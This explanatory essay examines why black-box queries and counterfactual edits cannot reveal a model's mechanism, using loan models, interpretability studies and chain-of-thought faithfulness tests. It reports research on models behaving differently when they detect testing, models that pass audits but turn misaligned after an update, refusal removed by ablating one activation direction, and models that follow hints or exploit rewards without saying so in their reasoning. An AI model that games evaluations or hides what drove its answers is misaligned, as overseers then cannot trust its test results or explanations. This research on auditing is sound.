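A random sample is also an unreliable guide if the model treats test queries differently from real ones. A 2026 argument about language models starts from this possibility. It concerns whether a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as it should wherever people use it. Developers usually judge this from a limited set of tests.

The argument assumes that the tests cover only some of the situations a model could meet, and that models can respond to signs of being tested, such as standard wording in their instructions. It also assumes that an aligned model and a misaligned one could behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere. The test results would then be equally probable for either model, so developers could not determine which one they had by analyzing the results. The argument's term for this is "normative indistinguishability".

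The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the last assumption. The bank's rule and its rival with the cap on savings also agree on every query the outsider tried and disagree elsewhere, and neither responds to being tested. Cues matter because they undermine the usual remedy of running more tests. In a simulation published with the argument, a program had to cross a grid without falling into lava, and every test layout had guard rails. One version always steered away from the lava, while another took risky shortcuts wherever rails were scarce. Over 100,000 runs each, both failed about 0.01 per cent of the tests. In layouts where rails appeared only half the time, the careful version failed 0.02 per cent of runs and the other 48 per cent. A handful of tests without rails would probably have been enough to tell the two versions apart, but another 100,000 with rails would not.

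An auditor of a loan model might make the same mistake by submitting only incomes in whole thousands of pounds when real applicants earn sums like £31,427. The auditor can reduce the problem by making the test applications resemble real ones. Suppose the best possible guesser, shown an equal mix of test and real applications, could identify only 51 per cent correctly. Then the frequency of any behaviour that depends on the application alone could differ between the two groups by at most 2 percentage points. That limit helps rule out frequent misbehaviour, but it is twenty times the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 clean queries seemed to guarantee.

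The argument also comes with a purpose-built example, a small version of Llama trained to print one label when its instructions included a statement that it was being evaluated and another when they included a statement that it was in real use. It printed the right label every time on new prompts. This proves that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. When those statements were reworded, the model printed the right label in only 16 per cent of 2,880 trials and neither label in two-thirds of them, so a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

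The argument describes alignment as a hidden property, but the two models it compares behave differently, even if only in situations nobody has tested. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that agree on every input must also agree on the property. Alignment is testable by this definition if it means good behaviour on every input, though the tests may be impossible to complete. If it instead means having certain aims, and two models could differ in those aims while agreeing on every input, no number of queries would determine whether a model is aligned.

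The proposed remedy is to also examine the model's internal activations, though partial access may not be enough. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that many different changes to the activations have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, even with access to one layer.

Query results also apply only to the version of the model that was queried. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes language models that pass all the standard black-box tests but become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. Models that give the same answers can have different weights, so the same update can affect them differently.

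## Models that compute the same function in different ways

If two language models give the same answers to every query, querying them cannot show which one an update will corrupt. Black-box counterfactual explanations have the same limit.

A counterfactual explanation gives a model's output for an applicant's real data and for an altered version. If it adds that no smaller change would have had the same effect, it also describes the outputs for all the nearer versions. Given a measure of distance, these are all facts about the decision function. Two functionally equivalent models have the same decision function, so any counterfactual explanation that is true of one is true of the other. If their mechanisms differ, no set of counterfactual explanations, even one covering every possible input, can reveal which mechanism produced a decision.

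### Two loan models with the same decisions

Model A is the second bank's rule, which adds income to twice savings, subtracts ten if the postcode is flagged, and compares the total with a threshold of 60. Model B is the rival rule, which stops counting savings above 20. A few more queries would probably distinguish the two, because they decide many applications differently.

Model C is harder to expose. It uses the postcode flag to estimate the applicant's ethnic group. Suppose 80 per cent of people in flagged postcodes belong to a certain group, compared with 10 per cent of people elsewhere. Model C looks up the percentage for the applicant's postcode, records her as a member of the group if it is above 50, and subtracts ten points from everyone recorded as a member. In all other respects it works like model A.

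The refused applicant scores 46 under both models, and the same changes would get her the loan under either. An auditor could submit all 20,402 possible applications to each model without finding a disagreement. If he thought beforehand that the bank was three times as likely to be using model A as model C, he should still think so afterwards, because each result was as probable under one model as under the other.

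Now suppose the bank improves its estimates of ethnic group by taking surnames into account. A woman in an unflagged postcode has an income of 46 and savings of 8, which gives her 62 points and a loan. Her surname is ten times as common inside the group as outside it, which raises the odds that she belongs to the group from 10:90 to 100:90, or about 53 per cent. Model C now records her as a member, deducts ten points and refuses her. A man with the same income and savings in a flagged postcode has 52 points and no loan. His surname is a tenth as common inside the group as outside it, which lowers his odds from 80:20 to 8:20, or about 29 per cent, and model C now approves him. Model A doesn't estimate ethnic group, so its decisions don't change.

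The auditor could not have predicted this from his complete list of decisions. The postcode flag and the group estimate had always gone together, so he could not tell from any application which of them caused the ten-point deduction.

### When the difference matters

For many purposes it doesn't matter which model the bank uses. The applicant can plan her savings the same way under either. An auditor who compares refusal rates across ethnic groups will get the same figures, and people in flagged postcodes are refused the same loans.

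The difference matters to someone who has to predict what will happen when the bank changes the model or the data behind it. If the group's share of the population in flagged postcodes falls to 40 per cent and the bank updates its figures, model C will stop deducting points there, but model A will not. The difference also matters to an applicant who objects to the bank guessing her ethnic group, regardless of how the guess affects her loan.

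*Position* (McCormick, 2026) calls a question about a mechanism "identified" when its answer is the same under every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. The paper is about scientists who use machine learning to look for mechanisms in nature, but the definition also fits audits. Whether the bank's model estimates ethnic group is not identified, because models A and C both fit the decisions but differ on this point. Whether it uses the postcode flag at all is identified, because a program that never read the flag could not produce decisions that depend on it. Counterfactuals can therefore rule out some mechanisms, which is sometimes enough for an audit.

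The definition also mentions assumptions. If the auditor learned that the bank holds no population figures, he could rule out model C as described without submitting any applications. McCormick's historical example is similar. For much of the nineteenth century, the fact that people fell ill near sewers was compatible with both the theory that bad air caused disease and the theory that germs did. More cases of illness near sewers would not have settled the question, because doctors needed evidence that separated the smell from the microbes.

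### Older versions of the argument

Philosophers debated this question about people before anyone asked it about neural networks. In "Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory" (1970), W. V. Quine imagined two grammars of English, one modeled on Latin grammar and the other modern and streamlined, that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Some linguists claimed that speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, but what English speakers say fits both. Quine thought the claim made sense only if it was linked to something speakers were disposed to do beyond accepting some sentences and rejecting others.

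Gareth Evans described such dispositions in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One theory of the language has 100 rules, one for each sentence. Another has 21 rules, one for each word and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, but they describe different speakers. If a speaker with the 21 rules learns a new name, she should at once understand it with all ten predicates. If she forgets a name, perhaps after a brain injury, she should lose ten sentences together, whereas a speaker with 100 rules could lose any one of them alone. Evans's evidence comes from changing the speaker, just as the surname example separates model A from model C by changing the program.

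In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. He held that a theory of the mind has to aim for strong equivalence. Part of his evidence was how long people take to solve problems, since two methods that give the same answers may slow down differently as problems get harder. Timing the two addition programs would give an auditor the same kind of evidence.

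Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) compares a more extreme pair, an intelligent person and a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. The machine would do as well as the person in any test by conversation, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

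Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations to store, but Block only needed it to be conceivable. An auditor of real machines can use the same kind of limit to rule out lookup tables. A table of 20,402 loan decisions would fit on any phone, so the bank's model might be one. A table covering every possible photograph made of 150,528 numbers would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the auditor can be sure that an image classifier isn't a table. He knows this from the limits of computer storage, though, and not from the classifier's answers.

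### Recurrent and feed-forward networks

These examples use invented pairs of systems. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a pair from simple artificial neurons, then measures how much trained networks with the same behaviour differ internally.

The first network in the pair is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into one another. It has four units, each either on or off. At every update, a unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on, but it errs between 15 and 22 per cent of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads it two updates later. By then, unit 1's original value has returned through each of the other three units. The other units' original values have each arrived twice, so they don't affect whether the total is odd or even. The output would always equal the input if the units made no errors, but with these error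 rates it does so about 58 per cent of the time.

The second network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7 per cent of the time, and there is no feedback. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads unit 3 two updates later. The output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², also about 58 per cent.

He and colleagues chose these networks because they differ in integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts work as a whole. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has none. One theory holds that consciousness is integrated information. Critics of that theory had already argued that a feed-forward network, one with no feedback, could imitate any recurrent one. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of the kind they study has a feed-forward counterpart that behaves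 identically at any one chosen delay.

The match holds only at that delay. If the experimenter waits for two more updates, then by the same arithmetic the recurrent network's output equals the original input about 51 per cent of the time and the chain's exactly 50 per cent. It would then take about 10,000 perfectly recorded trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the right network. He and colleagues calculate that reading one interior unit gives the same odds in about 17 trials, and reading all four units gives them in about four.

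### How much evidence a test can give

He and colleagues express this difference as an "information distance". Take a claim about a mechanism, such as "this network has more than zero integrated information". Among all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, some are harder than others to tell from the real one in a given experiment. The information distance is the average evidence that each trial gives against the hardest, if the experimenter divides her trials in the best way. In symbols, it is

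D\* = max over *w* of the minimum over θ′ of Σ *wₐ* KL(*Pₐ* ‖ *P′ₐ*)

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms under which the claim is false, and *a* over the experimenter's possible actions, such as setting an input and reading an output. *wₐ* is the share of trials that use action *a*, and *Pₐ* and *P′ₐ* are the probabilities of its results under the real mechanism and the rival θ′. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of a result's probability under the real mechanism to its probability under the rival. It is zero when each result has the same probability under both mechanisms.

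An experimenter who accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of asserting a false claim needs, on average, at least ln(20)/D\* trials to be sure of asserting a true one. If D\* is 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If D\* is zero, no number of trials is enough, because any rule that keeps the risk to 5 per cent will assert a true claim no more often than a rule that ignores the results and asserts it at random 5 per cent of the time.

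Any experiment that consists of submitting applications has a D\* of zero for the claim that the bank's model subtracts points for an estimated ethnic group. An experiment that read only the final score would too. Even partial access to a model's internals may not distinguish one mechanism from another. When one of the four units in the recurrent network was not recorded, He and colleagues found mechanisms that produce identical data but differ by up to 1.13 bits in integrated information. The maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits.

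### Equal accuracy and equal function

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of six binary digits and output after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 networks reached 100 per cent accuracy. There are only 64 such strings, so networks that get all of them right make the same decisions on every possible input.

He and colleagues used interchange interventions to find where each network stored the running answer, replacing the activations of a group of units with those from another input. They counted a group as sufficient if the output then followed the other input more than 90 per cent of the time. The smallest sufficient group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, but a network's decisions did not indicate which size it had.

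Circuit size depends partly on the 90 per cent threshold. A network whose best pair of units succeeds 91 per cent of the time has a circuit of two, while one whose best pair succeeds 89 per cent of the time has a larger circuit, though the two networks may work in almost the same way. During training, one network's circuit size fell from four to three when its best group of three units crossed the threshold, with no change in what the network could do.

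The same caution applies to the language models in the study. He and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design whose training differed only in the random starting point. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another, but only at the last word. The results therefore show which heads deliver the answer, not how the model computed it. The table gives the smallest set of heads that passed the 90 per cent threshold in each model.

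| Model | Accuracy | Layers of the heads in the smallest sufficient set | Success rate of that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7, 8 and 8 | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 8 and 10 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 8 and 10 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 8 and 10 | 97.5% |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 8 and 10 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 8 and 9 | 95.6% |

The heads have different numbers in each model, but a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads in a layer along with their weights would not change the model's output. Compared by layer, four of the five models with different seeds look alike. GPT-2 small is less like the others, because its best pair of heads succeeds only 47 per cent of the time.

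These six models are also not functionally equivalent. The least and the most accurate must disagree on at least 0.9 per cent of the prompts, and their answers to other kinds of text may differ much more. Someone could therefore tell them apart by querying them, but would not learn from the answers which heads had produced them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, have a similar set of models whose differences are known. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva turned each program into 100 different transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. This is evidence that accuracy doesn't reveal a model's method,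 but it doesn't cover models that agree on every input.

He and colleagues repeated their analysis on seven newer language models, with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. Before each audit, they registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough", along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They established 220 of the 223 claims, 89 per cent of them within the predicted range of interventions. Three models from the same family named the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads to deliver the answer, and the other two needed exactly three.

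Five of the models refused between 65 and 91 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but at most 1.4 per cent after He and colleagues removed a single direction (one pattern across many units) from the models' activations. The original refusal rates did not show that the refusals depended on this one direction.

### Two ways to add

Arithmetic is useful for studying different methods because the right answers are known. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained to add as people do on a clock, where 10 plus 3 makes 1, but with 59 hours instead of 12. Earlier researchers had found that such a network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock algorithm and reported that some networks use a different one, which they called Pizza.

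The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and so does every other pair whose midpoint is on the line from 2 to 8. A network can therefore determine the sum from the line the midpoint falls on. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The trained networks largely avoided this problem by using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each.

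For two inputs *a* and *b*, the idealised versions of the two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer *c*. On a circle where neighbouring numbers are an angle *w* apart, the Clock score is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), and the Pizza score is that score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. On the clock face, the extra factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3 but 0.5 for 0 and 4, although both pairs add up to 4. Someone who sees the scores can look for this pattern, as Zhong and colleagues did, but the answers alone don't show it if both networks get all 3,481 possible sums right.

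McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reexamined these networks and doubt that the two algorithms are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they treat both as versions of a more abstract method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which determines a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates that are close together on that cluster's own circle, and the answer is the candidate that the clusters have in common.

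In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one said to use Clock and the other Pizza. They found the same disc-shaped pattern in the first layer of neurons in both. They also trained hundreds of new networks, and the two designs were again almost indistinguishable. In both designs, the neurons responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the mark of Pizza. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of combined, produced a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard even this as the same family of solutions, because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc.

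If they are right, Clock and Pizza are a poor example of training producing two mechanisms for one function. The argument about models A and C still holds, because it needs only one such pair to be possible. But the dispute shows that whether two models share a mechanism depends on the level of description. The two programs from the first loan example are the same at the level where both add, but only one has a carried digit that could be lost. An auditor can choose the level based on what he needs to predict. If a fault or an update would affect two models differently, he needs a description detailed enough to distinguish them.

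Large language models also add in unexpected ways. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, the reply described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

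Both methods give 95, so the correct answer can't distinguish them, but mistakes might. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A rough estimate that comes out too high could give 105, which forgetting to carry never would. A tester who saw many errors of both kinds would have some reason to doubt that the model uses the school method. These errors are evidence only because a model that makes them has a different decision function from one that carries correctly. The tester must also have thought of the second method, since many other methods could produce the same answers and mistakes.

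### When the function fixes the weights

The best reply to the functional-equivalence argument is mathematical. For some kinds of neural network, the function determines the weights almost completely, so someone who knew every output could work out what is inside. Milli and colleagues' method already comes close to doing this for networks with one hidden layer, which it rebuilds by finding where the output bends.

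The word "almost" allows for two changes to a ReLU network that leave its function the same. One can reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, or double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. Neither change affects how the network works in any way that would matter to an auditor.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that if no layer is wider than the one before it, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only changes to the weights that always preserve the function. For every such architecture, they construct a network whose function no other weights can produce, except reordered or rescaled versions of its own. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), by David Rolnick and Konrad Körding, describes a way to recover the weights from queries that often works in practice as well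 as in theory.

So black-box queries can sometimes reveal a mechanism, if the auditor knows enough about which mechanisms are possible. But these results assume a lot.

The first assumption is that no other network of the same architecture computes the same function, which isn't true of every network. Phuong and Lampert show only that some networks satisfy this assumption, and Rolnick and Körding point out that the exceptions are not vanishingly rare. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) gives a simple exception. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be anything without changing the function. Such a unit has no effect on the output, but it could after an update.

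The auditor also has to know the architecture. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that networks with different architectures can be functionally equivalent too, as happens when engineers remove units that a network doesn't need. Models A and C could differ in this way, with model C having one more unit. An auditor who didn't know how many units to expect couldn't tell from the outputs which of the two models he was querying.

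The theorems also treat inputs as numbers that can vary continuously. Suppose the extra unit in model C is a ReLU unit that receives the postcode flag. It outputs 1 for a flag of 1 and 0 for a flag of 0, so model C matches model A on every real application. But the auditing method of Yadav and colleagues, using straight-line distance, found a nearest counterfactual with a flag of −0.33. At that value, model A adds 3.3 points to the score, while model C adds nothing because a ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative number. An auditor who could submit impossible applications and see exact scores would find the extra unit, but the bank's form accepts only 0 or 1, and its letters give only a yes or no.

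These assumptions are realistic in some audits. If a bank tells a regulator that its model is a ReLU network with one layer of ten units and hands over the weights, the regulator can submit queries to check that the model in use matches. Where the theorems apply, a full match would show that the weights are right as well as the decisions. The results are little help for a commercial language model, because they cover simpler networks than transformers and the company may not disclose the architecture.

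An auditor who recovered model C's exact weights would find a unit that outputs 1 for flagged postcodes, but the unit would not be labelled "ethnic group". In the version of model C that looks up population figures, those figures make clear what the model is estimating. In a trained network, the auditor would have to find out what else changes the unit's output, for example by adding surnames to the input and checking whether the output changes.

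## Counterfactual tests of language models

Suppose a third bank has no formula and gives each loan application to a language model, a network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The applicant writes a letter about her income, her savings and her reasons for wanting the loan, and the model replies "yes" or "no". An auditor can still use counterfactual probing, which means editing the input and comparing the outputs, as with the rulers in the skin photographs. But changing one detail without affecting others is harder in a letter than on a form, and the model may give different answers to the same letter.

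### Edits and approval rates

Incomes and savings are numbers, so a bank can define a distance between two applicants, even if the choice of distance is arbitrary. Application letters have no natural distance between them. Adding the word "not" can change a letter's meaning more than rewording every sentence. Auditors of language models therefore usually pick an edit they care about, such as changing the applicant's name, and make it in many letters, rather than search for the nearest letter that would get the loan.

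Even a small edit changes several things. If Emily becomes Lakisha, a reader may guess a different race, but also a different age, class or home town. An edit can also have effects unrelated to meaning. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) replaced one passage of a model's reasoning with a passage from elsewhere to test whether the original passage influenced a later one. A replacement with a different number of tokens shifts the position of every later token, which can change the output by itself, so Lorup used replacements of exactly the same length. A name swap can also shift later tokens, because a rare name may take three tokens and a common one only one.

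The replies also vary by chance, because language models usually pick each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others. If the model approves a certain letter 60 per cent of the time, two runs of the unchanged letter will disagree 48 per cent of the time. An auditor who changes the name, runs each version once and gets different answers has therefore learned very little. Two queries were enough to check the first bank's letter only because that model always gave the same answer to the same letter.

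So he has to compare rates. Say he submits 1,000 letters under one name and the same 1,000 under another, and the model approves 60 per cent of the first set and 54 per cent of the second. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance if he repeated the whole test, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is about 2.7 standard errors. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 1,000. With only 100 letters under each name, the same gap would be less than one standard error and he could conclude nothing. He also has to keep count of how many edits he tries. If he tried 100 harmless ones, he would have about an even chance of finding at least one gap this large.

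The test shows that changing the name changes the average approval rate for letters like these. Even if the model always gave the same answer to the same letter, the 6-point change could come from 60 letters losing their approval, or from 200 losing it and 140 gaining it. The test also doesn't show why the name matters. The model might infer the applicant's race, penalize rare names, or react to the shifted tokens. The auditor could try to separate these explanations with further edits, such as comparing equally rare names or stating the applicant's race, but each new edit could also change something else.

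### Name swaps in hiring and lending

In 2003, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they sent employers invented résumés with randomly assigned names. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model 116 short scenarios, including decisions about hiring and credit, and varied the race and gender of the person involved. They reported that telling the model not to let these characteristics influence its decision worked well. Another team reached the same conclusion with real résumés.

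Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this would still hold with a prompt closer to one a company might use. They changed only the names on 111 real résumés from the information technology sector. Each prompt told the model that it was screening candidates and included one of four warnings against bias. With the simple version of the prompt, Black and white candidates' interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

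They then added a real company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, then came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. (For that last test, Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model, since Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

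Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about wanting people from all backgrounds were responsible, so they deleted every such phrase and ran the test again. The gaps stayed about the same size, which ruled out that explanation but left the cause unknown.

An auditor who had run only the simple test might have reported that these models treat Black and white candidates alike. His queries would have been accurate, but the report would be a function claim, and the model's input includes the prompt around the résumé, which he had kept fixed in a form no employer would use. The figure of 11 points isn't an estimate of what happens in real hiring either. The "realistic" prompts had no detailed job description, and Karvonen and Marks cite a large study with job descriptions and locations that found gaps of only 1 to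 2 points. The experiment does establish that the gap can change a great deal when the prompt does, in ways that Karvonen and Marks could not predict.

The same doubt applies to lending. Tamkin's scenarios were about a paragraph long, and Karvonen and Marks used realistic prompts only for hiring. Their hiring results are a reason to distrust a short credit scenario that shows no gap, but they are not evidence that a longer one would show a gap, or in which direction.

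In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a college alumni group to each résumé, either from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models again favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates. A college signals prestige and region as well as race, so the swap alone could not show which of these mattered. The evidence that it was race came from inside the models. Karvonen and Marks found directions in the activations that distinguished race and gender in a separate set of scenarios, and neutralised them while the model read the résumés, which is impossible with black-box access. The gap shrank to below 2.5 points.

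### Refuting a stated reason

Unlike the loan formula, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks searched this text with keywords and a second model in the conditions where gaps had appeared, and found no mention of race or gender. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name, but the name's influence never appeared in its written reasoning.

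Suppose a model rejects a job application under a white man's name, citing the candidate's lack of database experience, but accepts it under a Black woman's name. The experience is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. If the result holds over repeated runs, the stated reason is not a full account of the decision. Several explanations remain possible. The model may have judged the same weakness more harshly under one name, the name may have tipped a decision that was otherwise close, or the model may have settled on an answer first and then produced an acceptable reason for it.

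An auditor can also test a stated reason directly. Suppose the third bank's model refuses an applicant and writes that her savings are too small. The auditor multiplies the savings in her letter by ten, runs both versions many times, and finds that the model still refuses her nearly every time. This refutes the claim that larger savings would have got her the loan. It doesn't show that savings have no effect, since she might need a higher income too, and it doesn't reveal what did lead to the refusal. To find that, the auditor would have to think of the right edit, as someone had to think of chest drains. Claims about reasoning steps, such as Claude's claim to have carried the 1, are even harder to test this way.

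The stated reasons may also affect the decision. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, reran some of the résumé prompts on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and kept the eight on which its answers varied. They generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, then restarted the model from each sentence to see how much that sentence changed the chance of an interview. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified, for example, made a rejection much more likely. The name also affected how often the model wrote certain influential sentences. The name could therefore lead the model to write "overqualified", which could in turn lead to a rejection. The chain of thought would then leave out an earlier cause without stating a false one.

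### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

When a model evaluates a résumé, nobody knows in advance which influences a candid explanation should mention, so some experimenters introduce an influence themselves. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

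Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They put a suggested answer into the question, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models' answers shifted towards the suggested answer or (A), but their written reasoning didn't mention these influences. Those models are now obsolete, and developers have since used reinforcement learning (rewarding models for good results) to train reasoning models that write much longer chains of thought. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of these with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had followed it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When models learned to exploit hints for reward during training, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

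Young (2026), who also reports those figures, ran a similar test in *Lie to Me* on twelve open-weight reasoning models. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer after reading one of the five text hints. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that his blunter hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

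Results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young scored every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search accepted any chain of thought that used telltale words, such as "professor", and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
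|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Of all the hints, models acknowledge the professor's most often when a keyword search does the scoring, but second least often when a judge asks what the answer depended on. A likely reason is that a model can mention the professor and then claim to have worked out the answer for itself. The keyword search counts this as acknowledgement, but the judge does not. Young's conclusion that models are least open about social pressure therefore depends on the scoring method.

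What an auditor finds also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of chains of thought and in none of the answers, so a customer who saw only the answer would get no sign of what had influenced the model.

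These rates can also be too low because a model that is unsure between four options may switch to the hinted one by chance, and Young ran each version of a question only once. If 20 of 100 switches happened by chance, a model that always disclosed the hint's influence would mention it in only 80. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a random guess is unlikely to match the hint, and by counting only cases in which the model was right before it saw the hint. Macar and colleagues addressed it by running each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without.

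Training can make a model depend on hints it rarely mentions, even in simple arithmetic. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports an experiment in which each problem came with a hint that was right 75 per cent of the time, so a model could score about 75 per cent by copying it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, while the rate at which it mentioned them stayed low and unstable. Changes to the training made the model more open about using the hints and less dependent on them.

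### Omission or unfaithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the output. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text could list everything that affected a large network's answer. In their tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced such chains of thought with an ellipsis, the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, so some of the reasoning had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

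Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several replies would mention the hint. For the professor's hint and Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance was close to 90 per cent with 16 replies. A 13 per cent chance of a mention in each reply is enough to produce that figure, so someone who reads a single reply could still miss the hint about 87 per cent of the time. Extra replies hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in data tags or in a pattern of black squares. They take this difference between hints as a sign that the method can tell omission from something worse. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, only that a missing hint doesn't prove that one is unfaithful.

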